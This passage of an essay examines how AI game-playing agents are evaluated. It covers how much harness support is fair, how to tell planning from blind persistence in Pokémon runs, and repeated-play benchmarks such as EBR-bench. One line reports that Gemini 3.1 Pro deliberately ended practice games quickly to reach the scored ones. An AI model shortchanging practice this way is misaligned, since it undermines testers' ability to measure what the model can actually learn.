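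With no harness, the models made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed and got caught in loops of dialogue. Karten and colleagues conclude that a harness is a prerequisite for any progress. That held for the models of 2025, but the baseline is harsh, because a model that keeps no record of earlier screens has no information about which doors it has already tried. A notepad is a much smaller addition than a planner and four helpers.

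General coding harnesses, which are programs that let a model work on software, did poorly too. The organisers connected Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI to the game with tools for reading its state, pressing buttons and finding paths. The agents still lost track of their progress, and they lacked a reliable record of what they had finished and what came next. Since they had a pathfinder, getting from one square to another can't have been the whole problem.

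Of the 22 teams that entered the race, six reached all 15 milestones.

| Player | Time to the first badge | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 0:18:00 | |
| Heatz (1st) | 0:40:13 | Networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | 1:14:43 | Reinforcement learning |
| Average human players | 1:22:05 | |
| Anthonys (3rd) | 1:29:17 | Language model with pathfinding and a prompt for each of seven phases |
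| Deepest (5th) | 2:04:29 | Language model with a guidebook |
| Organisers' harness | About 2:24 | Gemini 3 Flash, average of several runs |

Junik Bae, who entered as Heatz, called the winning method Scripted Policy Distillation. It works as follows:

1. A language model divides the route into subgoals and writes a small test in code for each, which reports whether the agent has reached it.
2. For each subgoal, the language model writes a script that plays that part of the game. If the script fails, the model reads a short log of what happened and revises the script or the subgoal.
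3. Once every script works, neural networks learn to imitate them.
4. The networks then practise by reinforcement learning. At first they take the script's action instead of their own one time in ten, and this falls to zero as they improve.

The trained networks found shortcuts that weren't in the scripts, such as shorter routes, avoidable battles and quicker ways through menus. They finished in about half the average human time. But the final run was played by a specialist system for the first hour of Emerald, and the 40 minutes don't include any of its training. The language model showed that it could analyse the game and write working programs for it, which is arguably more impressive than steering a character around, but the 40-minute time doesn't measure that ability.

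The entry from Deepest shows that harnesses can't be ranked on a single scale from less help to more. Its designers withheld hidden map data, so the pathfinder used only squares the agent had seen. But they also gave the agent reference pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart and a guidebook for each milestone, which told it to choose Mudkip as its first Pokémon because Mudkip beats the first gym. The entry was therefore a strict test of seeing and walking, but it left the agent little to discover about the game. The agent needed only 649 steps, against 1,608 for Heatz.

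### When the options play the game

The most extreme case so far is Jev, a decision model that is not a language model. In September 2026 its developer said that it had finished Pokémon Red in under a week. It made 16,150 choices for a total of $1.65, and it made each choice from a list of options that the software had prepared. When Jev had to choose buttons instead, it never got out of the first town.

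Jev's two results differ so much that most of the work must have been in preparing the list of moves, although choosing well from it also takes skill, since a long game offers many bad choices. Whoever lists the options as talking to the professor, entering the shop or walking north has already seen the screen, understood it and thrown out thousands of pointless moves. Jev also had help choosing from the list. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Claude Opus 5 coached it through its dead ends, where a run would otherwise have stopped.

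A good control is a program that chooses from the same lists at random. If it also finishes the game, only more slowly, the lists explain why Jev finished. If it makes no progress, Jev's choices mattered. The tester should run the program once with the coach and once without, since a good enough coach might get even a random player through the game. The same control would suit any harness with large ready-made actions, including CodeHack's NetHack skills.

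### Winning with less help

Meanwhile, other agents, including Gemini, have been finishing games with less help. Zhang kept adding to the harness during Gemini's first winning game of Blue but left it unchanged during the second. By Crystal, Gemini was building much of the harness itself, according to *Continual Harness* (milkkarten, 2026), a post by the researcher Seth Karten about a paper of the same name. Gemini named its own strategies, wrote out truth tables for puzzles (lists of what each combination of switches does) and turned loopholes into reusable routines.

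This harness gave the model fewer answers prepared by a person, but it also let the model write and run its own programs, an aid that human players on a Game Boy never had. This counts as less help only if writing programs to solve the puzzles is considered part of the model's own work.

Anthropic went further in June 2026. Its launch page, archived as *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, includes a time-lapse of Fable 5 playing the whole game from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. According to the page, earlier Claude models needed a complex harness. Fourteen months before, the best models couldn't find a staircase even when the blocked squares were coloured red.

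Some of that improvement may come from the game, because FireRed's graphics are more detailed than the original Red's. The *Research Notes* hobbyist had wondered whether models would see the later games better. But the game can't explain most of the improvement, since the agent had to cross every cave and maze without a pathfinder. The agent also still needed a harness to press the buttons and presumably keep notes, as in Hu's replication. Removing the map also doesn't remove the walkthrough the model remembers.

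The same page shows that an aid can help some models more than others. When Anthropic let its models keep files while playing Slay the Spire, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. So testing two models in the same harness doesn't guarantee that they get equal help. Fable 5 may be better at using notes, and it's reasonable to reward that skill, but the gap between the two models would be smaller without notes.

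### Harnesses that the model changes

In a self-modifying harness, the model chooses and builds its own aids. Karten's Continual Harness is the best-known example for long games. While it plays, the agent can edit four things: notes added to its prompt, a store of facts, "skills" (programs that carry out a procedure), and descriptions of helper models for reuse. The model's weights and basic prompt stay fixed. *Continual Harness* reports that in tests on Pokémon Red and Emerald, the agent started with no memory, no handmade tools and nothing specific to the game, and reached early to middle milestones.

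That result is more modest than finishing the game, but it is better evidence of general capability than a win with a ready-made boulder helper, because the agent has to think of any such helper itself.

In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a general harness for long tasks. It lets the model run code that keeps its data between turns and start copies of itself, and it leaves the strategy to the model. They report that the harness raised the score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 30% to 95.5%. The comparison is loose because they used the published results for the companies' harnesses after their own runs of those harnesses scored lower. The choice of harness made little difference to the final results on another task, speeding up the training of a small language model.

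*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by letting a model improve either its memory alone or the whole harness. On one grid game, Claude Opus 4.8 cleared all eight levels both ways, but took 271 actions with memory alone and 104 with the whole harness. People took 388. The two runs were fairly close until the last level, which took 133 actions with memory alone and 20 with the whole harness. On another game, the memory-only agent took 1,415 actions on the second level and still did not solve it, while the other agent solved it in 32. The memory-only agent was misreading the picture and had no tool for examining the pixels, so it kept adding notes based on the same mistake.

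A strict harness can also give a false result, since an agent that fails because it can't check what it saw may look as if it can't reason. Similarly, an agent that presses buttons a few seconds late in a real-time game can't show that it understands the game. In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol play a spaceship game in which the ship is gone before the button press arrives if the agent acts once per model call. Their harness also lets the model write a small controller program that keeps playing until something needs the model's attention. After three losses the model started a controller, and it won 86 seconds into the session.

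Harnesses clearly make a large difference to how well agents play, but so do models in a fixed harness. Karten concludes from this line of work that acting over long periods in a game world "is a harness problem, not a model-scale problem", but the evidence supports the first half of that claim better than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took several times as long as Gemini 3 Flash in the PokéAgent harness. Gemini 3 Pro finished far ahead of its predecessor in the Crystal race that Quantum Zeitgeist describes. Fable 5 finished FireRed after Anthropic had removed most of what earlier harnesses supplied.

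### Which help is fair

People who want a minimal harness argue that otherwise the test measures the developer's work. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warns that with too much support "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses", and that a good benchmark requires models to play mostly without specialised tools. Hershey had similar reasons for limiting his harness. He said it would be trivial to build a better Pokémon-playing program with Claude as one part of it, but that he had tried not to.

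Others respond that human players also get a lot of help, from their brains. Zhang doesn't regard Gemini's map as cheating, because people form a mental map without trying and the models of 2025 couldn't. The map also showed only places Gemini had been. *Research Notes* takes a similar position, allowing workarounds for things a model isn't built for, such as long-term memory and good vision, as long as the model still reasons and decides mostly for itself. *Prime Agent* argues more generally that a model should fail a test because the task was too hard for it, never because its harness lost information or blocked a useful action.

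The disagreement is partly about what the result is for. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could do a long job at work should allow it the files, code and helpers it would have there. But if the aim is to find out whether models have learned to see and navigate, the model must do both without help, even if that makes the run slow and dull.

But the argument about human faculties could justify almost any aid, since people can also plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. One way to limit it is to give the aid to human players and see how much it helps them. Coordinates printed on the screen or a red tint on the walls would hardly help people, who can already see where the walls are, so these aids replace a faculty. A program that walks the player through a maze or a friend who solves the boulder puzzles would save a person a lot of time, because such aids do part of the task. An automatic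 map falls in between. Most people can find their way around a small cave without one, but players draw maps of large mazes because they can't remember them well enough, and an automatic map records every square more reliably than any player could remember it.

How specific an aid is to one game seems to matter more than how powerful it is. A place to run code is very powerful, but a model can use it in any game or at work. A prompt reminding the agent to use Surf when its route crosses water is a small aid, but it is useless outside Pokémon. A tester measuring general capability can be generous with general-purpose tools but should be strict about game-specific help.

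### Fix the harness, then choose the game

The simplest protection against tailored help is to finish the harness before anyone chooses the game, so the developer doesn't know which obstacles, such as boulders, to write helpers for. The developer freezes the code and prompts and gives a dated copy to someone else, who then picks the game. After that, the developer may write only a small adapter that passes the screen to the agent and presses the buttons.

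This order rules out some aids without any debate about fairness. Code that reads a game's memory depends on where the game stores each fact, and a ROM hack may store it somewhere else, so a harness built in advance will mostly have to rely on the screen. Prompts about gym leaders are also ruled out. The agent can still have aids that could carry over to a new game, such as notes, summaries, a general critic and perhaps a place to run code. A tester who needs the game's memory to referee a nuzlocke can still read it with a separate program, as long as that program passes nothing to the agent.

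The agent may change its own harness during the run if that is part of the test, but each run should start from the same frozen copy, and the tester should save every version. If a software fault makes progress impossible, a good rule is the one Zhang set for his second run, which was to repair the fault and start again from the beginning.

The tester should then publish the harness, including the helpers' prompts, any differences in format between models, and a dated list of everything a person changed. In April 2025, nobody outside the two projects could properly compare the Claude and Gemini harnesses, because Hershey had released only a stripped-down version of his and Zhang had released nothing. The PokéAgent organisers published theirs, so anyone can run a new model in it. It also helps to run the same model with and without disputed aids, such as an automatic map or a pathfinder. If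 the agent gets through the caves only with an aid, the tester knows how much the aid helped and can report both results.

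## Telling planning from persistence

Even in a frozen harness, an agent that finishes a long game may have planned its way through or kept trying until something worked. The list of badges is the same either way, so the tester has to check the log to tell which happened.

### What each one looks like

Planning means acting now for a need that is several steps ahead. An agent that buys ten potions because the next cave has no shop is planning, but if it buys them because its team is already hurt, it is reacting. Persistence means continuing after a failure, and it is useful only if the attempts change. Outside battles, Pokémon is mostly predictable, so an agent learns nothing by walking into the same wall for the tenth time.

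*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) gives a usable rule for labelling steps in an agent's log. A failed first attempt counts as exploration if it rules something out or otherwise changes what the agent knows. Further attempts on a ruled-out branch, without a meaningful change, count as noise.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's escape from the Cycling Road in Pokémon Blue is a good example of useful persistence. The road slopes, so the game keeps pushing the player south, and the agent ended up on a square that was open only to the north. A person can get out by pressing buttons quickly, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the agent spent four hours trying to escape by walking, using an escape rope and digging before it found the solution, Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. Ordinary players never get trapped there, so the agent can't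 have learned the solution from a walkthrough. But this wasn't planning, because the agent had taught Fly to one of its Pokémon before there was any reason to expect the trap.

Planning and persistence can also occur together. After the same model lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water Pokémon, it spent more than 24 hours raising a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against Water, by about 25 levels in total. It then won the rematch. The plan was crude and slow, but the agent changed its approach after the defeat and prepared for a particular battle.

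An agent's written plan isn't enough to show that it is following one. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) warns that models often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their visible reasoning. The evidence is stronger when the agent gives something up to follow the plan, such as by spending money or taking a detour.

### Why wandering works

An ordinary role-playing game rarely takes progress away, so an agent that stumbles on the exit of a cave after a week ends up as far along as one that found it in ten minutes. Language models also don't get tired, and some of these agents got through long after a person would have given up.

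Pressing buttons at random still wouldn't be a practical way to finish the game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* first stated that random play had finished it, then corrected this because people had steered the known attempts. Commenters pointed out that a random player would take an absurd amount of time and might throw away something it needed. In a corridor closed at the near end, for example, a player who steps forward or back at random needs on average *n*² steps to reach the far end, where *n* is the length in squares. For 30 squares that is 900 steps instead of 30, and the game has hundreds of such stretches.

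Wandering works for a language model because the agent walks in straight lines, heads for doors and wins most of its battles, rather than acting truly at random.

Even unmodified Pokémon penalizes wandering in a few places. The Safari Zone costs 500 of the game's currency per visit and ends each visit after 500 steps, so an agent that keeps failing could run out of money. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 17 visits to collect the two required moves there in its first run, and 5 in its second. Leaving the Victory Road cave resets its boulders. Testers who have to use an unmodified game will learn the most about planning from places like these.

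### Claude Plays Pokémon, 2025 to 2026

Hershey's stream is the best record of both behaviours, because successive Claude models played the same game with comparatively little help from the harness.

| Model | Furthest point in Pokémon Red | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | The house where the game starts | Not published |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Third badge | About 35,000 in Anthropic's test; a public run had the same three badges after 200,000 |
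| Claude Opus 4 | Third badge | 54,000 when last reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road | 230,000 when last reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there, then months inside |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished in May 2026 | Disputed |

When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's three badges, it praised the model for trying multiple strategies and questioning its earlier assumptions. In the second run on the public stream, however, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon. Later it had to talk to a character called Bill to continue the story, but it kept revisiting the same buildings and suggested that the game might be broken. Hershey abandoned that run at 35,000 steps.

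In the third run, according to Engadget, Claude deliberately let its whole team faint to escape from Mt. Moon. This was a plan of a sort, since Claude accepted a loss to get out. But it only returned Claude to the last healing centre, not to the far side of the cave.

Opus 4.5, which began playing in late 2025, got much further. It took better notes and could usually follow a route again once it had written it down. Yet it spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, circling the gym of Erika, the fourth leader. To get in, the player has to cut down a small tree. Opus 4.5 knew it had to cut something, but it tried to cut through the roof. It eventually left to do Team Rocket's hideout, came back more than 13,000 steps later, and found the tree almost at once.

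The next long delay was in Silph Co., an eleven-storey office building where the player needs a key card lying on the floor. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (Bradshaw, 2026), written mostly by a friend of Julian Bradshaw's, reports that Claude spent just over 50,000 steps there, compared with 29,000 for the whole game before that. Claude had come to treat items on the ground as worthless, but one day it picked up the card for no apparent reason.

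Claude then got through the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps with a fairly disciplined search. It took the move Surf but left behind the gold teeth, which the player trades for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. It had mentioned Strength earlier. Claude spent another 112,000 steps on a mansion on Cinnabar Island because it couldn't work out which switches opened which barriers and wrote mistaken conclusions into its notes. It realised that it needed the teeth only after the mansion, and then used its notes to get back to them quickly.

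Silph Co. and the mansion took up about 162,000 of Opus 4.5's 230,000 steps, or 70%. In both, Claude seems to have found the item it needed largely by chance. Its eight badges are therefore mainly evidence of persistence, and much of that persistence wasn't useful. Claude's return for the teeth is better evidence of planning, although an agent that was planning ahead would have picked them up the first time.

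Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, roughly a seventh of what Opus 4.5 needed. Both models earned the same badges, so the badge count doesn't reflect the improvement. Hershey changes the harness fairly often, but probably not enough to explain a difference of that size. Opus 4.6 was then stuck on the boulder puzzles for months. It solved one by pushing the boulder onto every reachable square.

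Opus 4.7 finished the game, and the running thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* puts its time at 325 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives about 112,000 steps over multiple months. The two figures are hard to reconcile because together they imply about 345 steps an hour, while Opus 4.5 had managed about 160. The step count may be a mix-up, since 112,000 is also the number of steps given for Opus 4.5's time in the mansion. Steps had also changed by then, because Opus 4.7 could send longer sequences of button presses in each one. A commenter on Bradshaw's account suspected that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

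The winning run contains at least one clear piece of planning. After narrowly losing to Blue, the final opponent, Claude bought healing items and revives, and it remembered to use a revive in the last battle. It was also quicker to give up on an approach that wasn't working, but this sometimes wasted time. For example, when it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to get the move that lights the way, although the harness already marked the squares it could walk on.

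Bradshaw sees Opus 4.7 as the result of small improvements adding up, not a big leap over the models before it, and thinks better vision mattered most in Victory Road. That seems a fair reading, and it means the step from "stuck for months" to "finished" overstates how much the model's planning improved.

A month later, Fable 5 finished FireRed in just over 50 hours, compared with about 30 for an average person. The human figure comes from people who play a lot of games, so it may be too low. Anthropic published only short, edited videos, so outsiders can't search the log for plans or loops. The run was too short to include anything like Opus 4.5's weeks in Silph Co., though a remembered route may have helped Fable 5 finish quickly.

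### Four reasons for getting stuck

An agent that walks in circles for a week could have any of several problems, and they call for different tests.

One is poor vision. Bradshaw writes that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see the floor switches that the boulders in Victory Road have to cover. A viewer who commented on his account disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that one square looked different, guessed that it was an item or a decoration, and stopped investigating it. The viewer added that the model once wrote down what a switch looked like, and that this helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. If the viewer is right, the model could see the switch but didn't reason well about it or remember it. Similarly, Claude walked past Erika's tree while looking for an open path, then noticed it minutes later on the way back.

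If an agent can't see an object, it will either never mention the object in its log or call it something different each time. The tester can check by showing the model the saved screenshot in a fresh conversation and asking what is in it. A model that identifies the object there, but ignored it during play, doesn't have a vision problem in the ordinary sense. Fable 5's lost Pokémon Center in Hu's hack run is worth checking this way.

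The tester can also replace the pictures with text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an agent small text mazes and compares its moves with the shortest route, found by a standard search algorithm. The mazes range from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to full of walls. If an agent plans badly even in these mazes, improving its vision won't be enough. Models can misread text grids too, as the Dwarf Fortress attempt showed, so a list of which squares connect would be safer than a map drawn in text. The study ends each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest route, to filter out agents that are only moving back and forth. A tester interested in persistence would want to let those runs continue and see how they end.

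False information in an agent's notes can delay it even when it perceives the game correctly. In the later remakes of Pokémon Red and Blue, the guards of Saffron City want tea instead of a drink from the vending machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the games and spent many hours in Blue looking for tea, which doesn't exist there. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning". Once an error is in the goals and summaries, the model reads it again at every step and copies it into the next summary. Hu saw an extreme case in an early test, when a small model noted that all movement directions failed and then treated the note as true for more than 1,800 steps.

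The same claim will appear repeatedly in the log while the screenshots contradict it. To confirm that the note is the cause, the tester can reload a saved game, run it several times with that sentence and several times with only that sentence deleted, and see whether the agent gets out sooner without it. The tester could also plant a false note, such as that a certain road is blocked, and count the steps until the agent checks it.

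An agent shouldn't distrust all its notes, because rechecking everything is as slow as remembering nothing. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, including two near-identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon, and was in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges. One line in Opus's files recorded that a wall was solid along a stretch of twenty squares, and gave the step at which the agent had confirmed it. That line could save hundreds of steps, but if it were wrong about one square, the agent could miss the only exit. The step number is useful because it lets the agent or the tester go back to the evidence.

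Fixation on one goal can look much the same from outside. *Gemini 2.5* describes mazes where the goal looks close but the player has to go the long way round to reach it. In the Team Rocket maze, the staircase the player needs is just to the south, and Gemini kept trying to go south. It was stuck until Zhang added the pathfinder, a second Gemini, which solved the maze in one go when given the whole puzzle. So Gemini could work out the route, but didn't do so while playing step by step.

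A fixated agent's attempts will cluster on the side of the maze nearest the goal. The tester can build the same maze twice, once with the goal in view and once with it hidden, and tell the agent to find it both times. If the agent does worse when it can see the goal, fixation is the likely cause.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a broader form of the same weakness. It could train its team or move towards the next town, but it rarely did both on the same trip. Opus 4.7 sometimes made the opposite mistake, abandoning puzzles it could have solved and moving on to something else.

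Experiments outside role-playing games suggest that premature commitment is common. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had models search a branching tree of hidden rewards with a limited number of looks. Some branches start well but hardly improve, while others start badly and end much higher. With 36 looks, GPT-5 found rewards 62% as good as those found by a program a few lines long that picks branches at random but favors promising ones. With 60 looks, it reached 79%. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, reached 98%. GPT-5 is now an old model, but the result shows that a generally stronger model can be worse at exploring.

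JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same number of looks between several independent attempts and kept the best result. They prove that this can't help an ideal player in these tasks, but it helped the models. Similarly, when an agent gets stuck, a tester can start several fresh copies from the same saved game with no history. If the copies get out sooner than the original agent, its history was holding it back. This test can't distinguish fixation from a poisoned note, so the tester should also try a copy that keeps the notes but loses the recent conversation.

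Weak long-range planning is the hardest problem to establish, because other failures are easily blamed on it. Claude's failure to pick up the gold teeth is close to a clear example, since it had mentioned Strength and was near the item but left without it. But Claude might have ignored the teeth just because it placed little value on items on the ground.

A cleaner test would put a sign about a locked door early in a level, then a key, and the door itself at the end. If the agent leaves the key behind, the tester repeats the level with the sign's text in every prompt. An agent that now takes the key had forgotten the sign. If it still leaves the key, but picks up keys in a level where the door is right next to them, it isn't connecting the key with the later need for it. The tester can then move the door in that second level further from the key to find the distance at which the agent starts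 to fail.

A test of planning needs a chain of requirements that is new to the agent. *Gemini 2.5* cites as evidence of planning how the agent obtained Flash, the move that lights dark caves. The agent had to catch ten kinds of Pokémon, go back to find an assistant who hands over the move, fetch a Pikachu from storage and teach it the move. This takes a lot of coordination, but guides to the game list the same steps. Editing the game so that the assistant asks for something different would show whether the agent can work out such a chain itself.

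### Measuring it

These measurements can turn a tester's impression of a log into something that others can check.

| Measure | Points to planning | Points to blind persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in using a fact | The agent acts at the first opportunity | It passes the opportunity and returns much later |
| Repeated actions | A failed action leads to a different one | The same action in the same situation |
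| Dead ends revisited | It returns with a new item or idea | It returns with nothing new |
| Resources | It saves them and then uses them | It spends them at once or never |
| Comparison with a simple explorer | It needs far fewer moves | It needs as many or more |

The tester should measure the delay from the agent's first chance to use a fact rather than from when it learned the fact, because a good plan may involve remembering something for thousands of steps before it becomes useful. By this measure, Claude's delay with the gold teeth was more than 112,000 steps, because Claude was near them before the mansion and fetched them afterwards. The tester also has to check when the game revealed the fact. Fable 5 already knew about Oak's Parcel when it began Hu's FireRed run, so fetching it promptly was not evidence of planning.

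If an agent never uses a fact, the tester can ask about it afterwards. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests agents on the places they have just worked in, and concludes that insufficient exploration limits them more than poor recall does. In Silph Co., for example, an agent that never visited the room with the card failed to explore. One that visited the room but can't say what was there failed to remember, and one that can describe the card but left it behind failed to see its use.

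*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) counts an agent as looping if it takes the same action five times in a row, or if one action makes up half of all its steps. Those thresholds come from text-based household and science tasks. In Pokémon, walking down a road requires pressing the same button many times, so the count should include only repeats that leave the screen unchanged. Players also have good reasons to revisit towns, so another threshold, eight redundant visits to the same place, has a similar problem.

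Returning to a dead end can be useful persistence if the agent tries something new, even when nothing in the game has changed. Opus 4.5 went back to Erika's gym without having gained any item it needed, but this time it saw the tree. A tester should note what the agent does differently on each visit.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) measures the share of useful situations as |*U*⁺|/|*U*|, where *U* is the set of situations the agents reached over many attempts and *U*⁺ is the subset that lies on at least one successful attempt. This is misleading on a famous game, because an agent that remembers the route will score close to 1. On an unfamiliar game, a low score may be reasonable, since nobody can find the right corridor without trying some wrong ones. The measure is most useful for comparing two agents in the same new maze.

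Saving resources is easier to interpret when the tester knows why the agent did it. In Hu's FireRed run, Fable 5 had one Poké Ball left when it met a second wild Pikachu, and decided not to waste the ball on a duplicate. After the gym, when its best Pokémon was running out of attacks, its notes included an instruction to avoid battles until it reached the next healing centre. But an agent may hoard potions out of habit and finish the game with a full bag. In half the runs, the tester could add a sign warning that the next cave is long and has no shop. An agent that buys more only when it has read the sign is planning for the cave.

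The simple explorer is a baseline for the other measures. One version picks at random from the buttons or tools available to the agent. Another follows every branch to its end, comes back, and tries every door and item on the way. Suppose each of Silph Co.'s eleven floors has 500 squares to walk on. The exhaustive explorer would need at most about two moves per square, one going and one coming back, or about 11,000 moves for the whole building, ignoring battles and locked doors. Opus 4.5 took more than 50,000 steps, and one step could include several moves. By this rough estimate, a program with no understanding of the game would have found the key card several times faster.

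That program would have an advantage because it keeps a perfect record of where it has been. To make the comparison fairer, the tester could give it the same notes and the same view of the screen as the agent. The tester could also measure exploration without a goal. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) does this in text-based worlds by giving the agent 100 steps and counting how many of the important places and objects it finds. An agent that explores well without a goal, but does worse than the simple explorer when given one, is probably fixating on the goal.

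Beating the exhaustive explorer is stronger evidence of planning in some games than in others. In Silph Co., checking every square only takes time. In NetHack, the same program might starve before it finished, and in a nuzlocke it would walk its team through every patch of grass and into every avoidable fight. An agent that outlasts the explorer in either of these games must be choosing what to leave unexplored.

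## Testing whether the agent learns from repeated play

Gemini 2.5 Pro visited the Safari Zone 17 times in its first run of Pokémon Blue and 5 times in its second. Zhang had wiped its memory between the runs, so the improvement must have come from luck, his changes to the harness, or both, rather than from learning.

One playthrough can't show that an agent has learned. An agent that plays better in its fiftieth hour than in its first may have learned something, or it may just have a stronger team or have reached an easier part of the game. To tell which, the tester has to keep the task the same and change only how much experience the agent has.

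### The repeated-play design

The same agent plays the same game many times, carrying over only what its harness keeps, usually its own notes. The tester compares its later games with those of a copy whose notes are empty. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, describes a benchmark by Parth Asawa and colleagues that makes a similar comparison for software engineering and other work. They run every sequence of tasks once with memory and once without, and report the difference. In their results, leaving earlier tasks in the context window beat dedicated memory products.

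Taking the difference between the two scores also reduces the problem of contamination. A model that remembers a guide to the game will start with a higher score, but so will its copy with empty notes. The design still fails if the model already plays nearly perfectly, because practice can then barely raise its score.

The tester has to score the same number of games for both copies. Suppose an agent never learns, and its scores vary around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of two games will be about 1.1 points above its average, and the best of ten about 3.1 points above. Comparing those two figures would show a gain of about two points that came entirely from luck.

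### Ten or thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this kind of learning in Earthborne Rangers, a game in which the player explores a wilderness and takes on missions. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days, but the agent plays only the first five, over and over, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time.

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), agents played the game 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and the map. They were told that only the last fifth of their games would count, and were encouraged to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Notes were their only way to keep specific facts after the harness compacted (summarised) the record.

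Over 30 games, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player had reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

Much of the trouble came from fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so the cards serve as health, time and resources. The human expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, which leaves about 15 rounds in a day, while random play took 3.5, which leaves about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds. They often pursued an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were wearing them down, and they kept doing this game after game.

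The agents also tried few strategies. The player builds a 24-card deck before each game, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Counting only the main choices, there are 32 types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some never used another. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many decks as its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes stopped practising. From game 21 to game 24, it ended each game as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted. So the number of attempts a tester allows can overstate how much the agent practised.

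These agents might have failed either to find the right lessons or to apply them. To check, Epoch AI gave them a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. This guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, helped more. The models were apparently better at following specific steps than at turning general advice into good moves, so better notes alone would probably not have made them experts.

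### A stricter control

The July result rested on only one to three runs per model. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* documents the changes since then. From 27 July, each model had at least ten separate runs, later reduced to five for cost. A run normally consists of eight practice games and two scored games, and its score is the better of the last two. The revision also added a control, a copy that plays only two games and knows that both count. The difference is the learning score:

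learning score = best of games 9 and 10 − best of two games without practice

Both halves use the best of two games, so luck affects them about equally. The control can still take notes during its two games, because models compact their record several times in a single game and Epoch AI judged it impractical to switch notes and compaction off entirely. The learning score therefore measures the effect of eight practice games, but doesn't isolate how much of that effect comes from the notes.

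Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, reviewed the first version in July. It praised the game but doubted the test of learning, because the set-up might hold the agents back. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, and suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill. That is reasonable for comparing models as they are, but Epoch AI accepts that a low score therefore doesn't show what a model could learn with better software.

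The timing of compaction also affected scores, in opposite directions for the two models. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the harness compacted its record at 250,000 tokens instead of close to the limit of its context window. Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. A tester who tried only one setting could have ranked the two models wrongly.

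### Fifteen paid players

Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its benchmark designers' personal and professional networks to play the same version of the game between 15 July and 15 August 2026. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Their pay rose by a quarter if they scored 10 or more, which the organisers labelled "better than AI", and by half if they scored 15 or more. Two dropped out early, leaving 13 in the published results.

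The human players used a text interface built on the agents' game engine, with some colour and layout added to make it easier to use. They had ten games, and only the last two counted, but they could finish early if they declared in advance which two games to score. The best human score so far is all 21 objectives.

Researchers can't erase a person's memory, so the human learning score is the best score from the last two games minus the best score from the first two. People might have been less careful in early games that didn't count, which would exaggerate their learning, but Epoch AI read the records and saw nobody playing those games without trying. Some players already knew Earthborne Rangers and had less to learn. With only 13 people, a few experienced players could noticeably lower the average gain. A better comparison would report beginners separately.

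### Later models do learn

The July finding is out of date. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives when given ten games than when given two in one of Epoch AI's settings, and other leading models gained two to three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. He evidently doesn't count Opus 5.5, perhaps because its gain came from a single setting.

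The smaller gains are hard to measure. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two objectives, the difference in average score between five runs with practice and five without has a standard error of about 1.3 objectives. A gain of two objectives could then be luck, but a gain of five almost certainly couldn't.

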